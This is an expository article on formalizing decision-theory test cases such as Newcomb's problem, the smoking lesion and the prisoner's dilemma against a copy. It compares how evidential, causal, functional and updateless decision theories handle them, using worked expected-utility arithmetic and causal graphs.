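# Formalizing Decision-Theory Test Problems: Causal Graphs, Programs and Provability Logic

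## The test cases and the decision theories they separate

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard answer is to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the products, and choosing the action with the highest sum. Which probabilities to use is usually uncontroversial, but philosophers disagree when an action is evidence for something it does not cause. They have argued about these cases largely through a small set of thought experiments.

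The best known of these is Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Since Nozick published it in 1969, philosophers have written many variants, and rival theories of rational choice imply different choices in them. Some of these conflicts are real, but others arise because two people have filled in the same story differently. Formalizing a test problem means replacing the story with an exact mathematical object, which makes it possible to tell the two kinds of conflict apart.

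### Four cases

In Newcomb's problem an agent faces two boxes, a transparent box A that holds $1,000 and an opaque box B that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would one-box. Its predictions are correct 99% of the time, and the agent knows all of this. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, wrote only that the prediction is "almost certainly" correct. The 99% comes from later versions, including the one in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017).

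| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the transparent version, both boxes are see-through, so the agent knows what they hold before choosing. The predictor now fills box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take box B alone *on seeing it full*. The question is what an agent should do when it sees that both boxes are full.

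The prisoner's dilemma against a copy replaces the predictor with a second agent. The two agents, in separate rooms, each cooperate or defect. They reason in exactly the same way and know it, but neither can influence the other. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000; if both defect, each receives $1,000; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. The payoffs match the table above, with "the copy cooperates" in place of "the predictor expected one-boxing". Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the two are the same problem. He pointed out that Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's choice having no effect on the prediction, not on the prediction coming first or on anyone regarding it as a prediction. One good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of them in the same predicament and watch, and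 a fellow prisoner who thinks the same way is such a replica.

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion, not smoking, causes a fatal lung cancer. The lesion also makes people love smoking. People with the lesion get the cancer 99% of the time, and people without it get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Because readers know that real smoking causes cancer, *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) presents the same problem with a parasite that makes people both ill and fond of cats.

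### Four theories and their verdicts

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, which is the action that would be the best news about her situation.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, calculated as if an outside intervention had set the action. Only the action's effects can differ between options, and everything else, including the action's causes, stays fixed.

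Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted, whether in her own head, in a copy of her, or in a predictor's model of her.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), she chooses the policy that is best by her prior beliefs, without first conditioning on what she has observed. A policy assigns an action to each observation she might make. Wei Dai set out the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where the algorithm picked a single output for the single input it had received. McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011) gives the version that chooses whole policies. This version computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, selects the best mapping, and only then applies it to the input received.

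| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version, both boxes full | Dilemma against a copy | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate | refrain |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect | smoke |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate | smoke |
| UDT | one box | one box | cooperate | smoke |

No two of EDT, CDT and FDT agree in all four columns, which is why these cases have lasted. None of the columns separates FDT from UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that chooses among policies, but they use the simpler version because the two don't differ on the problems they discuss.

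The entries in the last column are the least certain. Some defenders of EDT hold that a self-aware EDT agent would smoke, and philosophers dispute whether the story is coherent. UDT's entry depends on how one reads Dai's informal proposal. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, take it to involve the same kind of dependence as FDT, and on that reading a UDT agent smokes. If UDT is instead read as choosing policies by the evidence they provide, the agent might well refrain.

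### The arithmetic

An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Conditional on one-boxing, the probability that box B is full is 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, box B is full only if the predictor has made a mistake, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A CDT agent treats the contents of the box as fixed, because nothing she does now can change them. Let p be her probability that the box is full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, so she doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is. This is an example of dominance, since the lower row of the payoff table is better by $1,000 in each column.

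CDT and EDT agents both maximize expected utility, yet they get different answers from the same table. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the difference to the columns, which represent possible states. On either theory, the agent weights the utility of an action in each state by that state's probability and adds up the results. But CDT requires states that the action does not causally influence, while EDT requires states whose probability is the same whichever action the agent takes. "Box full" and "box empty" meet CDT's requirement but not EDT's, so an EDT agent has to redraw the table with the columns "prediction correct" and "prediction mistaken", which have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 whatever she does. Neither row dominates there, and the expected payoffs are $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

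An FDT agent reaches the same two sums by different reasoning. She holds that one function determines both her choice and, nearly always, the prediction. If her procedure outputs "one box", the predictor's model of that procedure very probably output "one box" too, and the million is in the box. She treats her choice as more than evidence about the box's contents, but she does not believe that it affects the past.

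Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × q. These are equal at q = 0.5005. Below 50.05% accuracy an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does at any accuracy, so the two theories disagree even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. Lewis gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. He defines the predictor's reliability as the average of the probability that the prediction is correct given that the agent takes the thousand and the probability that it is correct given that she declines it.

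An overall accuracy of 99% does not guarantee EDT's usual verdict of one-boxing, because the predictor has to be accurate for each choice separately. In a town where 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is correct 99% of the time. But it is always right about two-boxers and always wrong about one-boxers, so Lewis's average is 50%, just under the threshold. An EDT agent who relies on the town's statistics expects nothing from one-boxing and $1,000 from two-boxing, so she takes both boxes.

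In the transparent version, an EDT agent has already seen the million, so her choice gives her no further evidence about what box B contains. She compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, as a CDT agent does, and takes both boxes. A UDT agent calculates as though she had not yet looked. Under her prior beliefs, the policy "take box B alone if it is full, take both if it is empty" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and the policy of always taking both is worth $11,000. So she takes only box B and leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million and would get it either way.

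Many philosophers find that absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, though he grants that those who act irrationally here mostly end up as millionaires. Yudkowsky and Soares think the aim is to end up with the million. They disagree with Schwarz about whether to judge an act from the agent's actual position, or to judge the rule she follows from a position before she had seen anything.

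In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a perfect copy, an EDT or FDT agent compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. A CDT agent defects, because defecting earns it $1,000 more whatever the copy does.

For the smoking lesion, Altair derives the general condition that an EDT agent indulges only if the ratio of the small pleasure to the large harm exceeds the amount by which indulging raises the probability of the harm. With the figures above, that ratio is 0.001, so she refrains if smoking would raise her probability of cancer by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Whether it would depends on how strongly smoking indicates the lesion, which the story does not specify. Yudkowsky and Soares specify it by relabelling their model of Newcomb's problem, so that the agent believes all smokers have the lesion and no abstainers do. The calculation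 then gives $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. A CDT agent smokes because her choice cannot affect whether she has the lesion, and smoking gains her $1,000. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion, unlike a predictor, does not model her decision.

### From a story to a decision problem

A missing structure in a problem description is harder to notice than a missing number, because each reader fills in a structure without thinking about it. For example, readers can interpret "the other player runs the same program as you" in two ways. One reader pictures two machines, each with its own copy of the program, so changing what one machine does leaves the other as it was. Another pictures a single abstract program on which both machines depend, so changing the program's output changes what both machines do. MacDermott and colleagues draw a graph for each reading and call the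 dependence physical in the first and logical in the second. If both readers follow the same rule, to set one's policy and see what follows, the rule leads to defection on the physical graph and cooperation on the logical graph. The readers could mistake this difference in how they interpret the sentence for a disagreement about rationality.

Something similar holds of the theories themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares, following earlier work by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, write the expected utility of an action a, for an agent who has observed x, as

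EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability that o would come about in the hypothetical case where she does a. EDT, CDT and FDT share this formula and differ over the hooked arrow. For EDT it is ordinary conditional probability, P(o | a, x). For CDT it is the probability of o after an intervention, written do(a), which sets the action from outside and leaves its causes unchanged. For FDT the intervention falls on the output of the agent's decision function. A story does not settle the value of any of these expressions until somebody has said what varies with what.

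A decision problem is a formal description of a situation with a slot for an agent. Once an agent fills the slot, the description fixes the outcome or the probability of each outcome. It has four parts.

- *Actions.* The list has to be complete, and its members must exclude one another. If the agent may toss a coin to decide, then tossing the coin belongs on the list, and the predictor needs a rule for it.
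- *Outcomes and their utilities.* In the cases above the dollar figures stand directly for utility, so that nobody can escape the problem by remarking that a second million is worth less than the first.
- *The link between choice and prediction.* This includes a probability for each choice, as the lazy predictor shows, and also the kind of link: whether the prediction depends on the act, on a trait that lies behind the act, or on the procedure that produces it.
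- *What the agent knows.* Here belong her observations and her prior beliefs, including beliefs about herself. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who is already certain that she will two-box cannot condition on one-boxing, an event of probability zero for her, and so she two-boxes however good the predictor is.

A test problem can be described formally as a causal graph with a node for the decision, as a program that calls the agent as a subroutine, or in other ways. Maitzen and Wilson argue that Newcomb's problem is ill-formed because its circumstances generate a regress, however reliable the predictor is. If the problem is given as an explicit model, anyone who calls it ill-formed has to say which part of the model fails.

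The theories need different amounts of information about the link between choice and prediction. MacDermott and colleagues note that an EDT agent can work from observed frequencies alone, and that a CDT agent could in principle learn what she needs from a randomized experiment in which someone assigns actions to similar agents and the predictor cannot foresee the assignments. An FDT agent needs to know which things depend on the output of a decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to discover this from observation, and they consider this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Anyone who formalizes a case for an FDT agent therefore has to specify those dependencies by hand, and FDT's verdict can be no better founded than that person's judgement about them.

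## What a story must specify before it can be formalized

Formalizing Newcomb's problem requires answering questions that the story leaves open. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, attribute the dispute to one such gap, because the arguments for one box and for two assume different probabilistic networks linking the choice to the prediction. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, fills in the story at length and concludes that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. The questions below apply to most of the test cases and are worth settling before choosing a formalism.

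| Question | Possible answers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the predictor read? | A trait, past behaviour, source code, a simulation | Whether the agent's reasoning happens anywhere else |
| What does it predict? | An act, or a policy | Whether a correct prediction is always possible |
| What does the accuracy figure mean? | Accuracy for each choice, or overall | Whether EDT gives a verdict at all |
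| What does the agent know about the method? | Anything from nothing to the exact rule | Whether the accuracy figure applies to her |
| May she randomize? | No, only at a penalty, or freely | Whether that figure still holds once she has settled on her odds |

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on a gene, or on how similar people behaved in the past, it relies on facts that predate the agent's deliberation. The case then resembles the smoking lesion, because a background factor influences both her choice and the contents of box B. If the predictor simulates her instead, her reasoning happens twice, and a program for the problem would contain a second call to the agent.

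The difference between predicting an act and predicting a policy shows up when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor fills box B if it expects the agent to take one box, and the rule doesn't specify what she sees. Neal notes that an agent who takes both boxes if she sees the million, and one box if she doesn't, will falsify any prediction. An agent who does the opposite will make any prediction come true. Under the usual rule, the predictor avoids this problem by predicting what the agent would do if she saw box B full, which is a fact about her policy.

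### Accuracy for each choice

The predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone shows that overall accuracy can be high while accuracy for one of the choices is low. Neal reports that Levi, in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978), took the story to give only the overall accuracy and concluded that the problem has no determinate solution, because an EDT agent needs the accuracy for each choice. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) explains that Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory has a place for such figures, in a second table beside the payoffs that gives the probability of each state given each act.

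Suppose 1,000 people play, and 950 take both boxes while 50 take one. The predictor is right about 855 of the two-boxers (90%) and 10 of the one-boxers (20%), so its overall accuracy is 86.5%. An EDT agent who relies on these frequencies values one-boxing at $200,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so she takes one box, although she thinks it is probably empty. If the predictor is instead right about 865 of the two-boxers and none of the one-boxers, its overall accuracy is still 86.5%, but she takes both boxes.

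Neal removes the ambiguity by requiring the predictor to have the same accuracy, R, for people who take one box and people who take two. He thinks this is what "a skilled predictor" means in the story.

### Neal's conditions

Equal accuracy is one of the thirteen conditions, labelled (a) to (m), in Neal's specification. The participants are human, and they include people who make each choice and people who think carefully. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It examines each participant without altering how she thinks, and then fills the boxes. She then goes into a room to deliberate, with ample time and the freedom to change her mind. She knows the set-up and the value of R, cares only about the money she receives, and plays once.

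The condition that does most of the work is (k). Let C be the event that the prediction is correct, A₁ and A₂ the acts of taking one box and two, and B everything the participant knows, including how her deliberation has gone so far. Condition (k) requires her own probabilities to satisfy

P(C | A₁ & B) = P(C | A₂ & B) = R.

In words, nothing she privately knows should change how accurate she thinks the predictor is about her, given either choice. Neal needs this condition because an EDT agent conditions on everything else she knows as well as her act. She can therefore use a success rate measured on other people only if she has no reason to think she is an exception.

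A story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal quotes, shows how easily (k) fails. On a game show, a contestant says that the oracle, which has a 99% success rate, asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and the story is meant to mock her for taking both boxes. But she can see that her friends all favour two-boxing, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further information about the box, so an EDT agent in her place would also take both.

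Randomizing can also break (k). Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart but cannot foresee the outcome of each person's randomizing. If it predicts each person's likelier act, it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 knows that it predicted one box, so for her the prediction is certain to be right if she takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes two.

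Nozick blocked this by leaving the opaque box empty for anyone who randomizes. Neal finds that restriction unmotivated. Where randomizing matters, he weakens (k) to require only that the participant's overall probability of being predicted correctly equals R.

### A predictor that could exist

Neal argues that Newcomb's problem, which philosophers often dismiss as science fiction, needs only a predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate, and that ordinary statistics could provide one. His predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as education, birthplace and brain volume, and estimates what share of each category takes one box.

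In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor forecasts the majority choice in each category, it is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make the two accuracies equal, it has to randomize, predicting one-boxing for everyone in the small category and for a random 13.9% of the large one. It is then right about 77% of each group.

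Collecting the data would take some deceit. People may answer a hypothetical question differently from how they would choose with real money, so the predictor has to persuade a sample of people that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of accuracy R, and observe their choices. If the results don't support that accuracy, the predictor starts again with a lower R.

An experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992) gives some idea of how accurately people's choices in Newcomb's problem can be predicted. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice from several dozen earlier answers, and 65% took one box. There was no such program, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to those answers would have correctly predicted about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and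 Tversky chose the rule and tested it on the same 40 people.

Whether (k) holds for such a predictor depends on what the participant knows. If she knows her own category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it, she knows the chance that the box is full and learns nothing more from her choice. If she has no idea which category she is in, as is likely when it depends on a gene or on brain volume, (k) holds exactly. If she knows something between these extremes, (k) holds exactly if her beliefs do not distinguish one category from another, and only roughly otherwise. Suppose R is 70% and two categories make up 80% and 20% of the population. If a member of the smaller category starts with no view about how either category tends to choose, she should put the predictor's accuracy at about 63%.

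Condition (k) is stricter than the disagreement between EDT and CDT requires. In the most lopsided case Neal computes, the participant's prior beliefs about the categories lead her to put the accuracy at 76.9% if she takes one box and 28.7% if she takes two. Lewis's average of the two is 52.8%, still above the threshold, so an EDT agent takes one box. This supports Neal's claim that the conflict could arise in real life, since participants don't have to be perfectly ignorant of how they differ from others.

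### Why Neal takes both boxes against statistics

Neal would take both boxes against this predictor, and he argues for this through a chain of cases that starts with the smoking lesion. Nearly everyone agrees that the agent in that case should smoke. Defenders of EDT can agree by using the "tickle defence". The agent notices her craving for cigarettes and infers from it that she probably has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it.

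Neal therefore changes the case so that everyone craves cigarettes and knows the facts, and the lesion works by making people more likely to follow a decision rule that recommends smoking. Before deciding, the agent can no longer tell from her cravings whether she has the lesion. He thinks she should still smoke, because she has the same causal reasons as before.

He calls the next case the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor makes one forecast for a whole population and puts the million in everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. A participant who starts with even odds between the two, and regards herself as typical, should be 80% confident after choosing that she is in the majority. An EDT agent therefore takes one box. But everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always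 leave $1,000 richer than the one-boxers.

In the last case, the predictor forecasts the participant's choice from the past choices of people in the same category. Neal argues that here too, some combination of upbringing, reading and genes influences both her choice and theirs. If she knew the details, whatever they were, she would take both boxes, so Neal concludes that she should take both without knowing them.

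A defender of EDT can accept the whole construction but reject the conclusion. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes at length, has answered a similar argument by John Pollock. In Pollock's story, a single gene explains the predictor's success, and a test would show the participant which variant she has. She would take both boxes after either result, so Pollock concludes that she should take both without the test. Ahmed replies that these are different problems, because her act is evidence of what the box contains before the test but not after it. Anyone who assumes that this change makes no difference is already assuming that EDT is false.

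Neal also uses the modified lesion case to make his point. He thinks an EDT agent would pay to learn whether she has the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer, which strikes him as clearly irrational. Whether she would pay depends on what paying is evidence of. Suppose that in Pollock's gene case the two variants are equally common and agreeing to the test is no evidence of which one she has. Then she expects $501,000 if she takes the test and then both boxes, but $800,000 if she takes one box untested and the predictor is 80% accurate. She would therefore refuse the test even if it were free. This is not the result Neal describes, but it is also awkward for EDT, since free information seldom seems worth refusing.

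The step between the last two cases in the chain is weak. When the predictor goes by category, one-boxers can point out that they are richer on average than two-boxers in the same population, which they can't do in the impersonal problem. In the 77% example, one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers $231,000. Neal's causal explanation for the gap is that the predictor fills the boxes of people in categories that mostly take one box. An EDT agent accepts this explanation but denies that it determines what she should choose. Neal acknowledges that he relies on intuitions about causation on this point.

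### Why CDT takes one box against a simulation

Neal thinks that a predictor using statistics will never reach an accuracy like 99.99%, because some people's choices depend on whether they happen to recall a particular memory or a pencil breaks. To be that accurate, the predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. He doubts that anyone could simulate a human being with complete accuracy, but he asks what would follow if the simulation were very good.

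He assumes functionalism, the view that anything with the right functional organization has a mind, whatever its material. The simulation is then conscious and cannot tell that it is a simulation, and neither can the real participant be sure that she is not one. If she is real, taking both boxes gains her $1,000. If she is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With even odds on each, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

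½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

at any level of accuracy. A CDT agent therefore takes one box. So does an EDT agent, for whom the advantage is $999,000 × R.

Taking one box keeps its advantage as long as the participant gives more than about one chance in a thousand to being the simulation, so the even odds hardly matter. But the simulated participant must care what the real one receives. If she doesn't, only the case in which she is real counts, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who may, for all she knows, be the real participant. At even odds, she would only have to value the real participant's dollar at a little over a tenth of a cent for CDT to recommend one box. However, his own conditions exclude any wish to affect what another participant gets, so the simulation has to count the real participant as herself to satisfy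 them. He also concedes that a participant who may be a simulation isn't sure that she is in the standard set-up, and that one could reject the case as a Newcomb problem for that reason.

It is tempting to say that the participant and her simulation are one person making one choice. Neal has a calculation against this. Suppose the predictor runs three imperfect simulations and goes by the majority, and that the real participant and all three simulations randomize independently, each taking one box with probability p. At least two of the simulations take one box with probability q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³, and the real participant expects

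$1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p).

The expected payoff is highest at p ≈ 0.99983, where it is $1,000,000.08. This is eight cents more than always taking one box yields, because one simulation taking both boxes can't change the majority. The real participant gets the extra $1,000 about once in 6,000 games, and two simulations very rarely take both boxes in the same game. A participant who doesn't know which of the four she is arrives at the same p and has no reason to change it. If all four had to make the same choice, randomizing would gain nothing.

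On Neal's account, a CDT agent can have to make opposite choices against two predictors with the same R, so a formal model that records only the accuracy doesn't determine her choice. An EDT agent takes one box against either predictor, without needing a view about consciousness.

Neal is unsure what FDT recommends when the predictor relies on statistics about past participants. Such a predictor doesn't model the agent's decision function, which suggests taking both boxes, but then FDT's defenders could no longer claim that it leaves its followers richer than CDT does. They could instead treat the past participants as running the same function as the agent, but Neal finds that extravagant. If the predictor runs a conscious simulation of the agent, he thinks FDT is unnecessary because CDT already recommends taking one box. He leaves open whether a predictor could model the agent's decision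 closely without creating anyone she could mistake for herself. If the agent is a program, an obvious candidate is a predictor that reads the source code and proves what it will output without running it. A CDT agent who knows the predictor works this way has no reason to think she is being simulated, so she takes both boxes.

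## Drawing the problem as a causal graph

A causal graph shows which parts of a situation influence which others. Four variables are enough to calculate what EDT and CDT agents expect from each choice in Newcomb's problem, and to find the step where their calculations diverge.

The underlying object is a Bayesian network. It consists of variables joined by arrows, with no route along the arrows that leads back to its starting point, and a probability table for each variable. The variables with arrows into V are V's parents, and V's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete assignment of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table:

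P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. Statisticians call this product the factorization of the distribution.

An arrow in a Bayesian network need not stand for a cause. MacDermott and colleagues draw one version of Newcomb's problem with an arrow from the decision to the prediction, because the two are correlated, although the decision has no influence on the prediction. In a causal Bayesian network every arrow stands for a direct causal influence. The network then also describes what would happen if someone set a variable from outside. For the intervention do(X = x),

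P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), multiplied over every variable except X,

for assignments in which X has the value x, and zero for all others. The table for X drops out and the other tables stay as they were. So setting X can change the probabilities of X's effects but never those of its causes, whereas learning the value of X can change both.

Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, illustrates the difference with a substance whose users get a certain disease less often. If this is because health-conscious people both take the substance and exercise, taking it is evidence of a lower risk. But the correlation disappears in an experiment that pays people to take it.

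### Four steps from the story to the graph

1. *List the variables.* Newcomb's problem needs the decision D, the prediction F and the payoff U. MacDermott and colleagues add that a causal model has to specify, for each variable, how one would measure it and how one would set it.
2. *Draw an arrow only for a direct causal influence.* The decision and the prediction both affect the payoff, so there are arrows from D to U and from F to U. There is none from D to F, because the prediction comes first, and none from F to D, because the predictor foresees the choice without controlling it.
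3. *Add a common cause for any correlation that is left.* D and F are still correlated. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, applies a version of Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause here: if two variables are correlated and neither causes the other, something else causes both. His candidate is the agent's earlier behaviour or state of mind. Call it the disposition T, with arrows to D and F.
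4. *Fill in the tables.* Each variable needs probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, including combinations that hardly ever occur.

The third step can go wrong if the agent has already observed something, because two independent causes become correlated once she knows that their common effect has occurred. Stern builds a new Newcomb problem this way in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*. Muggsy knows he is short. On his planet, two separate genes cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Muggsy would dislike smoking, and smoking doesn't cause cancer there. But if he abstains, he probably lacks the smoking gene, which makes it more likely that the cancer gene explains his height. An EDT agent who fears cancer enough therefore smokes, while a CDT agent abstains. A graph that explained this correlation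 with a common cause of smoking and cancer would be wrong.

### Newcomb's problem in full

Suppose that half of all agents are disposed to take one box and half to take both, that an agent acts on her disposition with probability 0.99, and that the predictor reads the disposition without error. The factorization is

P(T, D, F, U) = P(T) × P(D | T) × P(F | T) × P(U | D, F).

Since the prediction always matches the disposition, only four combinations have any probability.

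| Disposition and prediction | Decision | Payoff | Probability | After do(D = one box) | After do(D = both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One box | Both | $1,001,000 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | One box | $0 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | Both | $1,000 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.5 |

An EDT agent conditions on her decision. She keeps the rows in which she takes one box and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.99 for a full box and 0.01 for an empty one. She does the same for taking both:

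E[U | D = one box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | D = both] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

A CDT agent intervenes on D, which removes the factor P(D | T). The disposition keeps its prior probability of 0.5, and so does the prediction:

E[U | do(D = one box)] = 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

E[U | do(D = both)] = 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000.

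Both agents use the same graph and the same tables. The only difference is whether the factor P(D | T) stays in the product.

These values depend on the prior of 0.5. If only 1% of agents are disposed to take one box, the predictor's overall accuracy is still 99%, but it is right about only half of those who take one box. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 to an EDT agent and two-boxing about $1,100, so she still takes one box, though the difference is smaller. For a CDT agent, the value of one-boxing falls to $10,000 and that of two-boxing to $11,000, so the difference is still $1,000.

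The errors can also occur elsewhere in the graph. Suppose the disposition completely determines the decision, and the predictor misreads the disposition 1% of the time. All four expected values are the same as before, so they do not show which of the two models is right. The location of the error does matter for whether anything besides the agent's disposition could cause her choice.

### Why an influence diagram is not enough

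An influence diagram is a closely related graph in which the decision node has no probability table. The analyst instead assigns it the option with the highest expected utility. Arrows into the decision node show what the agent observes before she chooses.

This makes it impossible to represent the agent's disposition in Newcomb's problem. An arrow from T to D would mean that the agent sees her own disposition, and without a table for D there is no correlation between decision and prediction to condition on. The analyst can leave D and F unconnected, in which case two-boxing wins by $1,000, or draw an arrow from D to F, in which case one-boxing wins. Either way, the analyst has settled the case before applying a decision theory. MacDermott and colleagues therefore give the decision a distribution, and they treat the dispute between EDT and CDT as being about how expected utility should use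 that distribution.

Some philosophers think the table for D should be left blank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports Levi's view that deliberation crowds out prediction, so an agent has no degrees of belief about an act while deciding whether to perform it. James Joyce replies that the agent may have such beliefs, but that CDT doesn't need them. The calculation above supports his claim about CDT, since the do-formula discards the table for D, but an EDT agent can't calculate without that table.

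### The smoking lesion has the same graph

Let T be the lesion, D the decision to abstain or smoke, F whether the agent gets cancer, and U the payoff. The lesion influences smoking and cancer, and both of these affect the payoff, so the arrows are the same as in Newcomb's problem. If half of all people have the lesion, behaviour matches it with probability 0.99, and the lesion always causes cancer, the tables and the four expected values are also the same, with abstaining in place of taking one box.

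Any theory whose only inputs are this graph, its tables, the payoffs and the position of the decision node must therefore treat the two cases alike. It can recommend taking one box and not smoking, or taking two boxes and smoking. Many people want to take one box *and* smoke, so they have to find a difference between the cases that the four variables leave out.

The smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem may differ in what the agent has observed. The tickle defence adds a craving to the graph, on the path from the lesion to the act, and an EDT agent who has noticed the craving smokes. But an agent in Newcomb's problem may notice her own inclination in the same way. Ellery Eells, who developed the defence, accepted this and held that EDT recommends taking both boxes, so on his view the defence does not distinguish the two problems.

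Another candidate is a variable that appears in only one of the stories. Yudkowsky, in *Timeless Decision Theory*, extends causal networks to represent the agent as a computation correlated with other computations, such as the predictor's. This yields one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and the causal answer in Solomon's problem, a relative of the smoking lesion. Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that even a causal decision theorist should take one box, once the model includes the decision situation as a cause of the act. Both proposals change the graph but not the calculation done on it, so their critics have to explain what is wrong with the added variables.

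### Is a choice an intervention?

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that the two camps had misdescribed their dispute. In their view, it is about the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action that brings the event about. They add another cause of the decision to the graph, an intervention I with an arrow into D and no connection to the disposition. Taking one box is evidence of the disposition, but *intervening* to take one box is not. An agent who follows EDT's formula and conditions on I therefore calculates an expected payoff of $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both, and takes both. On this account, both camps can accept EDT's rule, and they disagree about whether someone who makes a choice is intervening.

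Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal graphs, thinks an agent should always see herself as intervening. In a phrase that Stern quotes, interventions "change the probabilities that acts normally obey". Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* extends Glymour and Meek's proposal to further decision problems. Stern argues that whether an agent should see herself as intervening depends on the details of the story, because an intervention needs a cause of the act that is independent of everything upstream in the graph.

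In Stern's favourable case, Moriah wants yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but her wish to dress up has nothing to do with her iron levels, so she can regard herself as intervening and would be foolish to worry that the make-up will leave her tired. By contrast, if a predictor is perfect, so that its prediction and the act could never differ, the act has no independent cause and nobody can intervene. Stern thinks the agent should then condition on her act and take one box.

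He reaches the same conclusion for some fallible predictors. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and fails only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent doesn't control the weather, so she can't exploit the 5% error rate, and she should compare an expected $950,000 for one box with $51,000 for both.

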